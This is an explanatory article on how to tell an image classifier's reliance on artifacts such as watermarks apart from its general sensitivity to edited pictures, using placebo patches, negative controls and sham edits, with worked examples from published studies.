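# Telling shortcut reliance apart from a general reaction to edited images

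## Why a changed prediction has more than one explanation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "horse" or "car". Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores on labelled pictures agree with the labels. The labels do not mark which part of a picture they refer to. If a logo or a ruler appears mostly with one class, a classifier that uses it may do as well as one that uses the object. A visible feature that is unrelated to the task but likely to occur with one class is called an artifact. Shortcut reliance is the model's use of an artifact as evidence for a class because the two appeared together in training. Researchers often test for it by pasting the artifact into a picture, or removing it, and measuring how much the scores change, but the edited picture differs from the original in more than the artifact.

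### The horse classifier and the source tag

The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty object classes. The photographs were collected automatically from Flickr, and the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a source tag at the bottom or bottom left of roughly 20% of the horse images. They compared two classifiers. One summarised local patterns in a grey-scale copy of the image as "Fisher vectors" and passed these to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two performed almost identically on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%,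 so it was impossible to tell from the test results that they worked differently.

The first hint came from heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its computed contribution to the score. For the Fisher vector model, the colour was concentrated on the tag in the lower left corner. When the researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also made a composite of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly found no horse in it, but detected one after they pasted in the tag.

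The car picture is an insertion test, which compares predictions on an image before and after the tester pastes in an artifact. The horse picture is a removal test, which makes the same comparison for an artifact the tester removes or covers. The two results agree, which is some evidence that the model relies on the tag, since a general reaction to edited pictures would not obviously lower the horse score in one case and raise it in the other. The second network's steady predictions also show that the retouched photograph was not damaged enough to change every classifier's prediction. They are weaker evidence about the Fisher vector model, which computes a separate block of numbers for each quarter of the picture. Anything new in the bottom left corner, such as a signature or a pale stone, enters the same block as the tag. Pasting a meaningless patch of the same size where the tag went in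 the car picture would test directly whether the model reacts to any change in that corner.

The heatmaps are now weaker supporting evidence. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, some on pictures where a translucent watermark was associated with dogs, some where it appeared equally often on both animals, and some with no watermarks. Five heatmap methods, including the one used in the horse study with the same parameters, highlighted the watermark in test pictures for all three kinds of model. Models with no reason to use the watermark therefore produced much the same heatmaps as models that used it. The case that the horse classifier relied on the source tag must then rest more on the edits, and on what a changed prediction after an edit means.

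### The prediction gap and its parts

Measuring a change in a prediction requires specifying a class and a scale. Many classifiers give each class a probability p between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), carry the same information but have no upper or lower limit. The choice of scale can affect which of two changes is larger. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is ten times as large as a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 in probability, but in log-odds (natural logarithm) the first is about 0.41 and the second about 0.70.

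Write x for the original image, x_A for the image after the artifact edit and s for the score of the stated class. The prediction gap is then

G_A = s(x_A) − s(x).

If the classifier treats the tag as evidence for "horse", the score for that class should rise when the tag is inserted and fall when it is removed. Testers usually average this change over many images. Some count changed decisions instead. In *Patch Shortcuts* (2021), Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues pasted suspicious patches into street scenes and recorded how often a classifier went from a correct answer to a wrong one.

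Several things feed into this single number. As a rough piece of bookkeeping,

G_A = M + E + C + I,

where M is the artifact's meaning to the model, E the effect of seams and odd pixel statistics, C the effect of losing whatever the edit covers, and I the interactions among these. Shortcut reliance shows up in M. Edit sensitivity, the model's tendency to change its prediction when an image is altered, whatever the alteration depicts, shows up in the rest. One measurement cannot fix four unknowns.

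An edit can change a classifier's prediction even when its traces are barely visible. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of a photograph that a classifier confidently labelled "tabby cat" but no longer recognised after a mask was applied, although the mask left almost imperceptible traces. An optimisation procedure produced that mask, so it is a worst case, unlike an ordinary cut-and-paste edge. Text-guided image editors can also alter parts of the picture they weren't asked to change, so *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks that each edit changes enough inside the intended region and little outside it.

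Pasting an object into an image can change a prediction by covering something the model relied on. The Fisher vector model in the horse study, for example, also recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the image. Pasting any opaque object over the water may well lower the boat score. A tester who suspected that object of being an artifact of some other class could easily mistake the drop for evidence of this.

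Interactions between an edit and the rest of the image are the least clear-cut of the four explanations. The same patch can have a different effect in a different place, so Rosenzweig and colleagues tried each one at every position on a grid. They also cite earlier work on object detectors in which a transplanted object changed the detection of things far from it. Clark and colleagues discuss another possibility for translucent watermarks, that a model may process the mark to discount it and detect the animal underneath more clearly. Such a model responds to the watermark without treating it as evidence for either class.

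Sometimes the explanations are hard to separate even in principle. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their deep network, the one that did not rely on the source tag, partly recognised aeroplanes by the strips of padding added to make rectangular photographs square. In training, these strips repeated the pixels at the photograph's border, so for aeroplanes they were mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output. This is consistent with a shortcut, because the new padding removed the blue strips. But the new padding also created a kind of border that was absent from the training images, and the change in output alone does not show how much each factor contributed.

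### Pictures unlike the training data

An image is off-distribution when it is unlike the images the model was trained on. Suppose someone pastes a sticker into the sky of a snapshot of a dog on a beach. The sticker has a perfectly straight border, casts no shadow, and stays sharp where everything around it is hazy. A classifier trained only on untouched snapshots has never processed such a combination, so its training did nothing to keep its scores stable on images like this. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the behaviour of deep networks on such inputs as "highly unpredictable".

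A classifier that reacts unpredictably to an edited image may not lower its scores evenly or show low confidence. If its probabilities must add up to 1, any probability that one class loses goes to the other classes, and with only two classes it all goes to the other one. Such a classifier can't output "none of these" unless its makers included that class. The Fisher vector model made this kind of error on an unedited photograph of a shipwreck on land, where it found evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

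Which class gains depends on what the strange parts resemble. Dabkowski and Gal point out that every way of deleting part of an image also introduces new evidence. Filling a hole with plain green, for example, may suggest grass and so raise the score of animals that usually stand on grass, such as giraffes. Blacked-out pixels can mislead in the same way. The suspected class can gain this way too. The patches that pushed a network towards "car" in *Patch Shortcuts* often contained edges, and a pasted rectangle adds edges of its own. Some of a movement towards "car" could therefore come from the border of the patch, and a tester who looked only at the direction of the change would attribute all of it to the content.

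In the cat and dog experiment, the models trained without watermarks reached an AUROC of 0.898 on clean pictures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. It fell to 0.871 when half the pictures of each animal carried the watermark, and to 0.847 when 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures did. These models could not have learned to associate the watermark with either animal, so the drops look like edit sensitivity.

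The last figure also suggests that, on average, the watermark pushed the scores towards "cat". A push towards "dog" would have raised mostly the dogs' scores in that final set and made the two animals easier to tell apart, but they became harder to tell apart. The runs varied a good deal (a standard deviation of 0.033), and some may have gone the other way. Still, anyone who suspected that the watermark was a shortcut for "cat" would probably have found a gap in the expected direction, although these models could not have learned that shortcut.

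### Placebos and negative controls

Medical researchers have long had to separate the effect of what a treatment contains from the effect of being treated. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) traces how "placebo" went from meaning an ineffective medicine that doctors gave to reassure worried patients to meaning the inert treatment in a drug trial. A good placebo often has an effect. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) explains why, using coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee drinkers with people who drink nothing measures the combined effect of the caffeine, the other compounds and the fluid, and fluid alone can temporarily raise some people's blood pressure. Comparing coffee drinkers with people who drink decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of the caffeine.

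An insertion test that compares the edited picture only with the original can't separate the effect of the artifact from the effect of editing the picture. Testers can control for this with a placebo edit, which matches the artifact edit in size, place and method but leaves out the artifact's content. They should expect the placebo edit to move the prediction somewhat. The placebo-adjusted gap measures how much further the artifact moves it, and is the gap under the artifact edit minus the gap under the placebo edit.

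Epidemiologists call the same idea a negative control. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen proposed negative controls in *Negative Controls* (2010) as a tool for detecting confounding and bias in observational studies. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their definition as two conditions. A valid control must have no causal link to the outcome (or exposure) under study, and it must share the sources of bias of the variable it stands in for.

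Eggers and colleagues illustrate this with Peisakhin and Rozenas's research on Russian television in Ukraine. Areas with a stronger signal for Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so without the broadcasts. So Peisakhin and Rozenas also looked at the signal for Russian sports channels, which depends on similar geography. They assumed that sports broadcasts do not change votes. Areas with better sports reception were no more pro-Russian, which made it less likely that existing political leanings explained the news result.

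Carried over to images, the conditions are these:

- The placebo edit shares the nuisance effects. It leaves the same kind of seam, disturbs the pixel statistics in the same way and covers the same content as the artifact edit.
- The placebo edit lacks the effect of interest. Nothing in it is evidence for the class, as far as the model is concerned.

It is hard to remove a cue completely without changing anything else in the image. Covering the source tag with a flat grey rectangle removes any lettering that means "horse", but it also removes the thin, high-contrast strokes that all lettering has, so a model that reacts to such strokes in general would wrongly appear to rely on the tag. Another photographer's watermark keeps the strokes but may be close enough to the original to count as the tag. Eggers and colleagues advise changing only what is needed to switch off the effect. A sham edit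 goes furthest in this direction. It runs the full editing pipeline but leaves the suspected cue as it was, much as researchers in sham brain stimulation attach the electrodes but never switch on the current. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a sham edit for a model that answers questions about pictures. On 500 examples, telling an image editor to remove an object shifted the model's answers much more than telling the same editor to preserve the picture.

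How much a placebo result should change our confidence in the original test depends on how likely the placebo test was to expose a problem. Let p₀ be the probability that a placebo test raises an alarm when the original test is sound, and p₁ the probability that it does so when the original test is flawed. In the analysis by Eggers and colleagues, an alarm multiplies the odds that the original test is sound by p₀/p₁, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). If p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.5, an alarm cuts the odds to a tenth, while the absence of one multiplies them by only 1.9. A placebo patch that doesn't change the prediction is therefore fairly weak evidence that the original test is sound, unless the patch resembled the artifact closely enough that an edit-sensitive model would probably have reacted to it.

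A placebo patch can also appear to have no effect because two errors cancel. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns of this problem in epidemiology. For example, the seam of the patch might raise the horse score by about as much as the loss of the grass beneath it lowers the score. The score would then barely change, even though the model is sensitive to both.

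## Placebo pastes: neutral patches, scrambled patches and random locations

The placebo for a pasted artifact is usually another patch in the same place, and the placebo-adjusted gap depends a good deal on which patch the tester picks. A grey square and a photograph of a teapot both lack the lettering of a source tag, but the square has no texture and the teapot may itself be evidence for some class.

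### Five kinds of placebo patch

The table lists five placebos, roughly from least to most strict. A stricter placebo has more in common with the artifact, so it leaves fewer other explanations for any gap that remains.

| Placebo | What it holds constant | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform patch, such as grey or black | Size, place, the content it covers, the outline | Colour, brightness, contrast at the border, all texture |
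| Patch in the artifact's mean colour | The same, and the average colour | The range of colours, texture, shapes |
| Artifact with its pixels shuffled | The same, and the value of every single pixel | The arrangement of the pixels, and so all strokes and shapes |
| Natural patch from an unrelated image | Size, place, covered content, ordinary photographic texture | Colours and content |
| Different object of equal salience | Size, place, covered content, and about the same contrast and sharpness | Which object it is, and which classes it appeared with in training |

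The order is only approximate. The mean-colour patch keeps everything the uniform patch keeps, and the shuffled patch keeps everything the mean-colour patch keeps. A natural patch doesn't fit this pattern because it has realistic texture but loses the artifact's colours.

A stricter placebo can also retain the feature the classifier relies on. If the suspected artifact is a yellow sticker, the classifier may well use the colour and ignore the shape. A patch in the sticker's mean colour would then affect the classifier nearly as much as the sticker does, and subtracting the patch's effect would remove most of the shortcut effect along with the edit sensitivity. A grey patch is the better placebo here, and the yellow patch is more useful for testing which feature of the sticker matters.

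Uniform patches are the easiest to make, but they are not neutral everywhere. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes attacks in which black patches of any size had no effect when placed on the background but a clear effect when placed on the object.

A flat patch both adds a border and hides part of the picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) uses a control to separate similar effects. The researchers cut pictures into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares, which created artificial lines where the squares met. They then copied only these lines, two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled picture. Accuracy fell more after the full shuffle than with the lines alone, so the lines did not explain the whole drop. The equivalent for a pasted sticker would be a thin frame cut from its outline, which leaves almost all of the original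 picture visible.

Shuffling an artifact's pixels produces a fine, noisy texture that is rare in photographs, and noise can itself change a model's output. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, studied object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. One detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". When the researchers blacked out everything except the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then put random noise in the area around the cat, the label changed to "dog".

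Natural patches avoid this problem, but their content may push the classifier towards a particular class. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) searched 265,457 images for patches that would make an ImageNet classifier mistake one class for another. For each of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, they pasted the ten best patches at random places. About 6.9% of these 50,000 patches had a success rate of at least 50%. Pasting in a picture of a cat, for instance, tended to make the classifier label an envelope a "carton". Even among patches cut from the middle of pictures of the intended class, only 10.4% reached that success rate after the same screening.

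A patch chosen at random should do this much less often than one chosen by a search. The risk also seems to depend on how similar the two classes are. When Casper and colleagues tried to turn pictures of clothing into traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 reached the 50% mark. If the classes are easy to confuse, a tester should therefore average over many natural patches, because any one of them may be evidence for the suspected class.

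To make a placebo object as salient as the artifact, the tester can measure the artifact's size, contrast and sharpness and match them. Sometimes the tester can get an even closer match by changing only the part of the artifact that carries its meaning. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. They made a placebo by painting over the word in the note's colour. Their models had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. With the note blank, the models in the main comparison chose correctly between 97% and 99.6% of the time. Across 99 models that match pictures with text, the word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

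Every version of these scenes has a note, so the effect of the note itself is unknown. But accuracy with a blank note is so close to 100% that the note can't have lowered it much on this task. The placebo here is the edited picture, while the picture with the word is an untouched photograph, so if editing alone lowered accuracy, the comparison would understate the effect of the word. Westerhoff and colleagues also typed the words back onto the painted notes, so that both pictures in a pair had been edited. The drop in accuracy remained, and for one older model it grew from 61 to 75 points. A meaningless scribble would be a stricter placebo, because a blank note has no pen strokes.

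### The street-scene experiment

Rosenzweig and colleagues compared three of these placebos on the same task. They used A2D2, Audi's public set of 41,277 traffic scenes, in which every pixel carries a label such as "car" or "building". They called an image "car" if cars filled at least 2% of it and "no-car" if cars filled 0.3% or less, and discarded the rest. They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer deep network, to tell the two apart, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. They treated the network as a black box, using only its outputs.

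To find candidate shortcuts, the researchers trained a second network, a BagNet, on the same task. A BagNet scores each small patch of the image separately, here 17 by 17 pixels, and averages the scores to get its answer, so they could see how much each patch contributed to "car". They collected patches whose "car" score was in the top 1% but whose pixel labels included no car. Many of these showed plants, buildings or rubbish, and the printed examples include a row of bins and a kerb.

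Finally, the researchers tested the patches on the black box. They copied each patch to 198 positions in its source image, one at a time, on an 11 by 18 grid. They counted an insertion as successful if the prediction changed to a wrong one. Copying within the same image keeps the lighting and camera the same, but nearly every edited image then contains the patch twice, so the test measures the effect of a second copy. At one of the 198 positions, the patch lands on itself and nothing changes.

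The insertions raised the black box's rate of false "car" answers from 10% to 20%. The researchers also pasted three kinds of placebo: random no-car patches with less extreme BagNet scores, shortcut patches with every pixel set to the mean colour, and shortcut patches with their pixels shuffled. The table gives the number of successful positions per image, out of 198. Each share is the placebo's count divided by the intact shortcut patch's count.

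| Pasted patch | Black box, mean | Share | Black box, median | Share | BagNet, mean | BagNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut patch | 20.59 | 100% | 17.00 | 100% | 67.42 | 28.50 |
| Random natural patch | 11.86 | 58% | 7.00 | 41% | 10.65 | 1.00 |
| Mean colour | 7.98 | 39% | 1.67 | 10% | 16.84 | 3.50 |
| Shuffled pixels | 5.27 | 26% | 1.25 | 7% | 12.24 | 1.00 |

Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude from the mean-colour and shuffled patches that edges and similar traces of the edit have a "base" effect, but that it is minor compared with the effect of the intact patches. This seems right for a typical image, since the median base effect is 10% or less. But the mean for a patch of plain colour is 39% of the intact patch's effect, which is hard to call minor. The means are so much higher because some images change at many positions, perhaps because the black box was already close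 to answering "car".

The random natural patches reproduce an even larger share, 58% of the mean and 41% of the median. This probably overestimates edit sensitivity. The researchers made sure that these patches contained no cars, but they did not rule out other things that tend to appear with cars. The patches came from what the paper calls the 50% quantile of BagNet's scores. If this means the upper half, a few of them could be strong shortcuts. By contrast, plain and shuffled patches lack the natural edges and textures that any real patch would add, so their shares may be too low.

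The paper also describes the scrambled patches as less successful than even the random ones. This is true for the black box but not for the BagNet, where the mean-colour and shuffled patches both have a higher mean than the random patches. So a placebo that is stricter in theory does not always have a larger effect, and its rank can differ between models. The BagNet's large gap between shortcut and random patches is also partly circular, because the researchers used the BagNet's own scores to select the shortcut patches. They did not use the black box in the selection, so its smaller gap is better evidence.

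Counting changed answers can also misstate how much of the effect comes from a patch's border. Suppose an image's score must rise by 2 units to change the answer from "no-car" to "car", and that the patch's border adds 1 unit and its content 1.5. The intact patch changes the answer and the plain patch does not, so the count puts the border's share at zero, although the border supplied 40% of the increase in score. The table gives shares of successful insertions, which could be quite different from the shares of the underlying change in score. The paper also gives no error bars for the counts, which come from 96 images.

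The plain patches may also have succeeded because the network confuses a plain rectangle on the road with a distant car. A patch of 17 by 17 pixels covers about 1.8% of a 100 by 160 image, almost the area of the smallest car that counted as "car" in training. Confusing the two would be a mistake about the object the network is supposed to detect, not shortcut reliance or a general reaction to editing.

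The experiment gives good evidence that the content of the shortcut patches affects the black box, since these patches beat all three placebos on both averages. It gives much weaker evidence about how large the remaining part is.

### Pasting at random locations

Testers paste the artifact at random locations to check whether its effect depends on position. They also paste placebos at random locations to estimate how sensitive the model is to patches in general, but both methods can be misleading.

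A random paste will sometimes cover the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted object across a dense grid of positions in 29 images and checked whether the detector still found the original objects. By a fairly loose criterion, the detections changed at 20.6% of the positions. When the researchers excluded positions where the pasted object overlapped an original detection, the figure was 4.5%. Much of the disturbance therefore seems to have come from the pasted object covering the original ones.

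A randomly placed artifact may cover the object, and a tester may mistake the resulting loss for shortcut reliance, as in the boat example. If a randomly placed placebo covers the object, the model seems more sensitive to editing than it is. Subtracting the placebo's average effect would then over-correct if the real artifact sits in a corner and never covers anything. Testers can avoid most of this by outlining the object in each image and excluding positions that overlap it.

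Leaving out the overlaps does not remove every effect of position. Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted a keyboard in two places, both far from a sign, and Google's text recognition read the sign differently each time. They also found changes when they copied an object within an image, so unfamiliar combinations such as an elephant in a living room cannot be the only cause. Some of these distant effects may be specific to detectors, which, unlike ordinary classifiers, discard candidate boxes that overlap a stronger one. When a patch hides one object, a discarded box may reappear.

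Many artifacts, like the source tag, also usually appear in one place. Suppose a classifier has learned to use a tag only in the bottom left corner, which takes up 4 of 198 positions. The tag raises the horse score by 0.50 there and has no effect elsewhere, so the average rise over all positions is only about 0.01. A tester who looked only at this average would conclude that the tag hardly matters, although the classifier relies on it heavily in pictures that have the tag in its usual corner.

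Placing placebo patches at random has a related problem, because general sensitivity varies across the image. In the street-scene experiment, the black-box model was highly sensitive to patches in the lower part of the image, especially on the left, where oncoming traffic drives, but patches above street level had almost no effect. An average over the whole image would therefore correct too little for an artifact that is usually on the road and too much for one that is usually in the sky. Rosenzweig and colleagues also found that shortcut patches worked in more places than random patches, which they take as further evidence that the content of the patches matters.

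The position of a tag can strongly affect how a convolutional network reacts to it, even though the network slides the same small filters over the whole picture. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) explain why in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. Near the edge, the filters extend past the picture, and many networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros. A patch near the edge then produces different outputs from the same patch in the middle, and each further layer can carry this difference deeper into the picture.

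To show that networks use an object's position in the image, Kayhan and van Gemert trained a small one to tell whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training pictures, red was on the left whenever the blocks were near the top and on the right whenever they were near the bottom. The network scored 99.8% on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the top and bottom positions were swapped, it scored 8.4%, although the order of the blocks was as easy to see as before. A version whose filters covered every pixel the same number of times scored 89.7% on both sets.

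In another experiment, a ResNet-18 could still tell whether a small picture was at the top left or the bottom right of a black canvas when both places were at least 128 pixels from the edge. No point in a standard 224-by-224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from the edge. These tasks made position unusually useful, so they do not prove that any given classifier relies on it. But they show that a classifier can use position, so a weak effect at random locations is poor evidence against shortcut reliance.

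The simplest remedy is to paste the artifact and the placebo at the same positions and compare them one position at a time. Write x_A,l for the image with the artifact at position l and x_P,l for the image with the placebo there. The placebo-adjusted gap at that position is

D(l) = s(x_A,l) − s(x_P,l).

The tester can average D(l) separately over the artifact's usual positions and over all others, leaving out positions that cover the object. If both averages are large, the model appears to use the artifact wherever it is. If only the average for the usual positions is large, the model may have learned the artifact and its place together. The averages can also differ because the placebo is a poorer match in some parts of the picture. For example, a placebo in the sky may have a much sharper border than one on dark ground.

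### When the placebo is stranger than the artifact

A grey square may be further off-distribution for the horse classifier than a source tag pasted in the same place. The tag appeared many times in the training images, but they may not have included any grey squares. The model may therefore react more strongly to the grey square than to the editing traces around the tag.

If the two patches cover the same pixels and the interactions are small, subtracting the placebo gap leaves

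G_A − G_P ≈ M + (E_A − E_P),

where M is, as before, the artifact's meaning to the model, and E_A and E_P are the effects of the unusual pixels in the artifact edit and the placebo edit. Suppose M is 0.20 and E_A is 0.05. A perfectly matched placebo would give an adjusted gap of 0.20. If the placebo is stranger and E_P is 0.15, the adjusted gap is only 0.10, and the correction has removed half of the shortcut's effect.

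A strange patch can push the score in either direction, so correcting for its effect can exaggerate shortcut reliance as well as hide it. If the grey square lowers the horse score by 0.15, E_P is −0.15 and the adjusted gap is 0.40, twice the true value.

A good placebo is a feature that appeared in the training data about as often as the artifact, but equally often with every class. In the photographs from Flickr, this might be a camera's printed date, which would be common in training without being evidence for "horse". Many datasets will not contain such a feature, and then the tester has to make a placebo and check how well it matches the artifact.

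### Checks on the match

One check is to compare the two edited images inside the model. A hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the tester can measure how far these lie from the features of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If z is the feature vector of an image, μ_y the average feature vector of class y in training and Σ_y the covariance matrix, which records how the features of that class usually vary, then

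d_y = (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (z − μ_y),

and the score is the smallest d_y over all classes. The inverse matrix gives little weight to directions in which the training images already vary a lot. If the artifact edit and the placebo edit have similar distances, they are about equally strange by this measure.

The weighting can hide an unusual colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions without ink marks and tested whether 40 different scores could detect pictures with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the other scores showed a similar pattern. When the mark did not resemble the lesions, scores based on hidden features lost 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for scores based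 on the model's output.

Their experiment with chest X-rays comes closest to a placebo test. They pasted squares of varying brightness, covering 1% of the image, at random positions. When the classifier had been trained on ordinary X-rays, in which the heart is bright, the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares more easily than dark ones. When they trained new classifiers on X-rays with darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect. The same square's score can therefore depend on what the classifier was trained to recognise.

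This matters for a tester who wants to match a black square to a reddish artifact, because the two may get similar distances even though the black square disturbs the model much more. In the skin pictures, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower with black ink and 20 points lower with purple ink than on clean pictures. Some of the drop may be because doctors tended to draw on more difficult lesions, since the pictures with and without ink came from different cases. Accuracy and the Mahalanobis score were only weakly correlated across colours (0.39), so a short distance does not guarantee a small effect. Anthony and colleagues reduced the bias for several scores by removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour.

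Feature distance is also a weak basis for matching placebos when the model does use the artifact. A source tag that counts as evidence for "horse" will tend to move an image towards the centre of the horse class in the later layers, which makes the image look more ordinary. A placebo matched on that distance may have to resemble horse evidence too, and would then cancel part of the effect being measured. Matching on early layers, which respond mostly to edges and colours, is probably safer.

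Testers can also use an out-of-distribution score that needs only the model's output. The simplest is the highest class probability, which assumes that a model is less confident about unfamiliar images. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) tested this score with models trained on skin images without rulers. On new images, it did no better than chance at separating those with rulers from those without, with an AUROC of 49.3% for one network and 51.9% for another. The Mahalanobis score reached 76.9% and 72.5%.

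To find out why, the researchers replaced each ruler with pixels from the same image and compared the predictions. Some rulers had made the model more confident, even though the training data contained no rulers. A placebo that makes a model confidently wrong would therefore pass as an ordinary image in a check based on confidence. The Mahalanobis score has the opposite weakness. It predicts errors poorly, separating correct from incorrect predictions on breast ultrasound images with an AUROC of only about 52%. Two edits can be equally far from the training data and still affect the prediction very differently, so Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score.

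Researchers can also train a separate classifier to tell edited images from real ones, which leaves the tested model out of the comparison. If the classifier detects the placebo edits far more easily than the artifact edits, the placebo edits are probably the stranger ones. Some of the real images must naturally contain the artifact, since otherwise the classifier can learn that any image with the artifact is edited.

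This check can fail if the classifier detects both kinds of edit nearly every time, which gives no useful ranking. This may happen because a classifier will recognise any grey square after a few hundred examples. Training the classifier on many other patches and keeping the two being compared for the final test makes this less likely. The classifier may also pick up traces that don't affect the tested model, such as small changes from resaving the file, or miss a feature the tested model is unusually sensitive to.

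Each of these checks can miss a bad match, so using several placebos that differ in strangeness is safer, such as the same natural patch with a soft, a sharp and a very sharp border. If the adjusted gap stays about the same across them, a small mismatch is unlikely to explain it. If the gap shrinks steadily as the placebo gets stranger, the result depends on how well the placebo is matched, and the tester needs a better one before estimating shortcut reliance.

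## Sham edits for background swaps and generated images

A neutral patch can serve as a control for a pasted sticker because it covers the same small area without the sticker's content. A patch no longer works as a control when a tester replaces the whole background behind an object or passes the whole picture through a generative model. The tester then needs a sham edit, which puts the picture through the same pipeline but keeps the suspected cue.

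### Why a plain background is not a placebo

Suppose a tester suspects that a classifier recognises fish partly by the water around them. The tester cuts out a fish, pastes it onto a street, and sees the fish score fall. A plain grey background would be the nearest equivalent of a grey patch as a sham edit, but it also removes the water. If the classifier relies on water, the fish score will fall on the grey picture too, and subtracting that fall would remove part of the shortcut effect. A mostly flat grey picture is also less like an ordinary photograph than a picture of a fish on a street.

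*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white or a noise pattern with weaker contrast at finer scales, to measure how much a model can recognise from the object alone. This doesn't show how much of the change after a background swap comes from cutting and pasting.

### Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a sham edit into ImageNet-9, the public set of test pictures they introduced in *Noise or Signal*. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, with 450 test pictures in each. A segmentation algorithm cuts out the object. To make a background without an object, the researchers fill the hole by repeating the largest strip of the photograph that lies outside the object's bounding box. They then paste objects onto backgrounds from other photographs.

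In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from a picture of the object's own class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a picture of a random class. A fish might therefore get another fish's water in Mixed-Same and a dog's lawn in Mixed-Rand. Both versions have rough outlines, repeated strips and mismatched lighting, but only Mixed-Rand breaks the link between background and class. The background gap is

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

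The table compares this gap with the drop measured against the original photographs. The last column shows the part of that drop already present in Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class. "Nine classes" means the network learned the nine broad labels from all the ImageNet pictures of those classes.

| Network and training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Drop from original | Background gap | Already in Mixed-Same |
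|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 34.9 | 13.6 | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 27.8 | 11.9 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 | 6.0 | 70% |
| ResNet-50, nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 | 14.3 | 31% |

Without the sham, a tester would blame the background for a drop of 19.9 points in one ResNet-50 and 20.7 in the other, and conclude that they rely on backgrounds about equally. With Mixed-Same as the baseline, the drop for the network trained on nine classes is more than twice the other's. Leaving out the sham can therefore inflate results by different amounts and hide a real difference between two models.

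Using a plain black background as the placebo would also give a wrong answer, because it removes the helpful scenery. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes scored 84.1% on objects against black, which would leave an adjusted gap of 8.5 points instead of 14.3.

Xiao and colleagues also say that a network trained on the original ImageNet-9 pictures needs the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. They counted pictures that the network got right in the original but wrong in Mixed-Rand, without using a sham edit for comparison. Its accuracy was 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. The drop to Mixed-Rand is 32.4 points from the originals but only 20.2 from Mixed-Same, which suggests that 35% is too high.

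### What Mixed-Same does not hold constant

The drop in accuracy from the originals to Mixed-Same reflects more than sensitivity to editing. The "bird" class combines 52 ImageNet categories, so a duck may be pasted onto a forest background from a picture of a woodpecker. A classifier that links ducks with water would lose a cue even in Mixed-Same. The background gap measures reliance on scenery associated with the broad class, but not on scenery associated with a narrower category such as ducks.

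Two other details probably make the gap smaller than it should be. First, the cut-outs keep small traces of their old background. A sliver of water around a fish adds little when the new background is also water, but may help the model recognize the fish when the new background is a lawn. Second, a randomly chosen background class will sometimes match the object's class. If all nine classes are equally likely, about one Mixed-Rand picture in nine has a matching background, and a gap of 14.3 points would be about 16.1 without these matches.

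Another version, Mixed-Next, avoids chance matches by always taking the background from the next class in a fixed order. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes scored 71.2% on it, 18.7 points below Mixed-Same. This result depends on which class comes next, so it is less suitable as a general measure.

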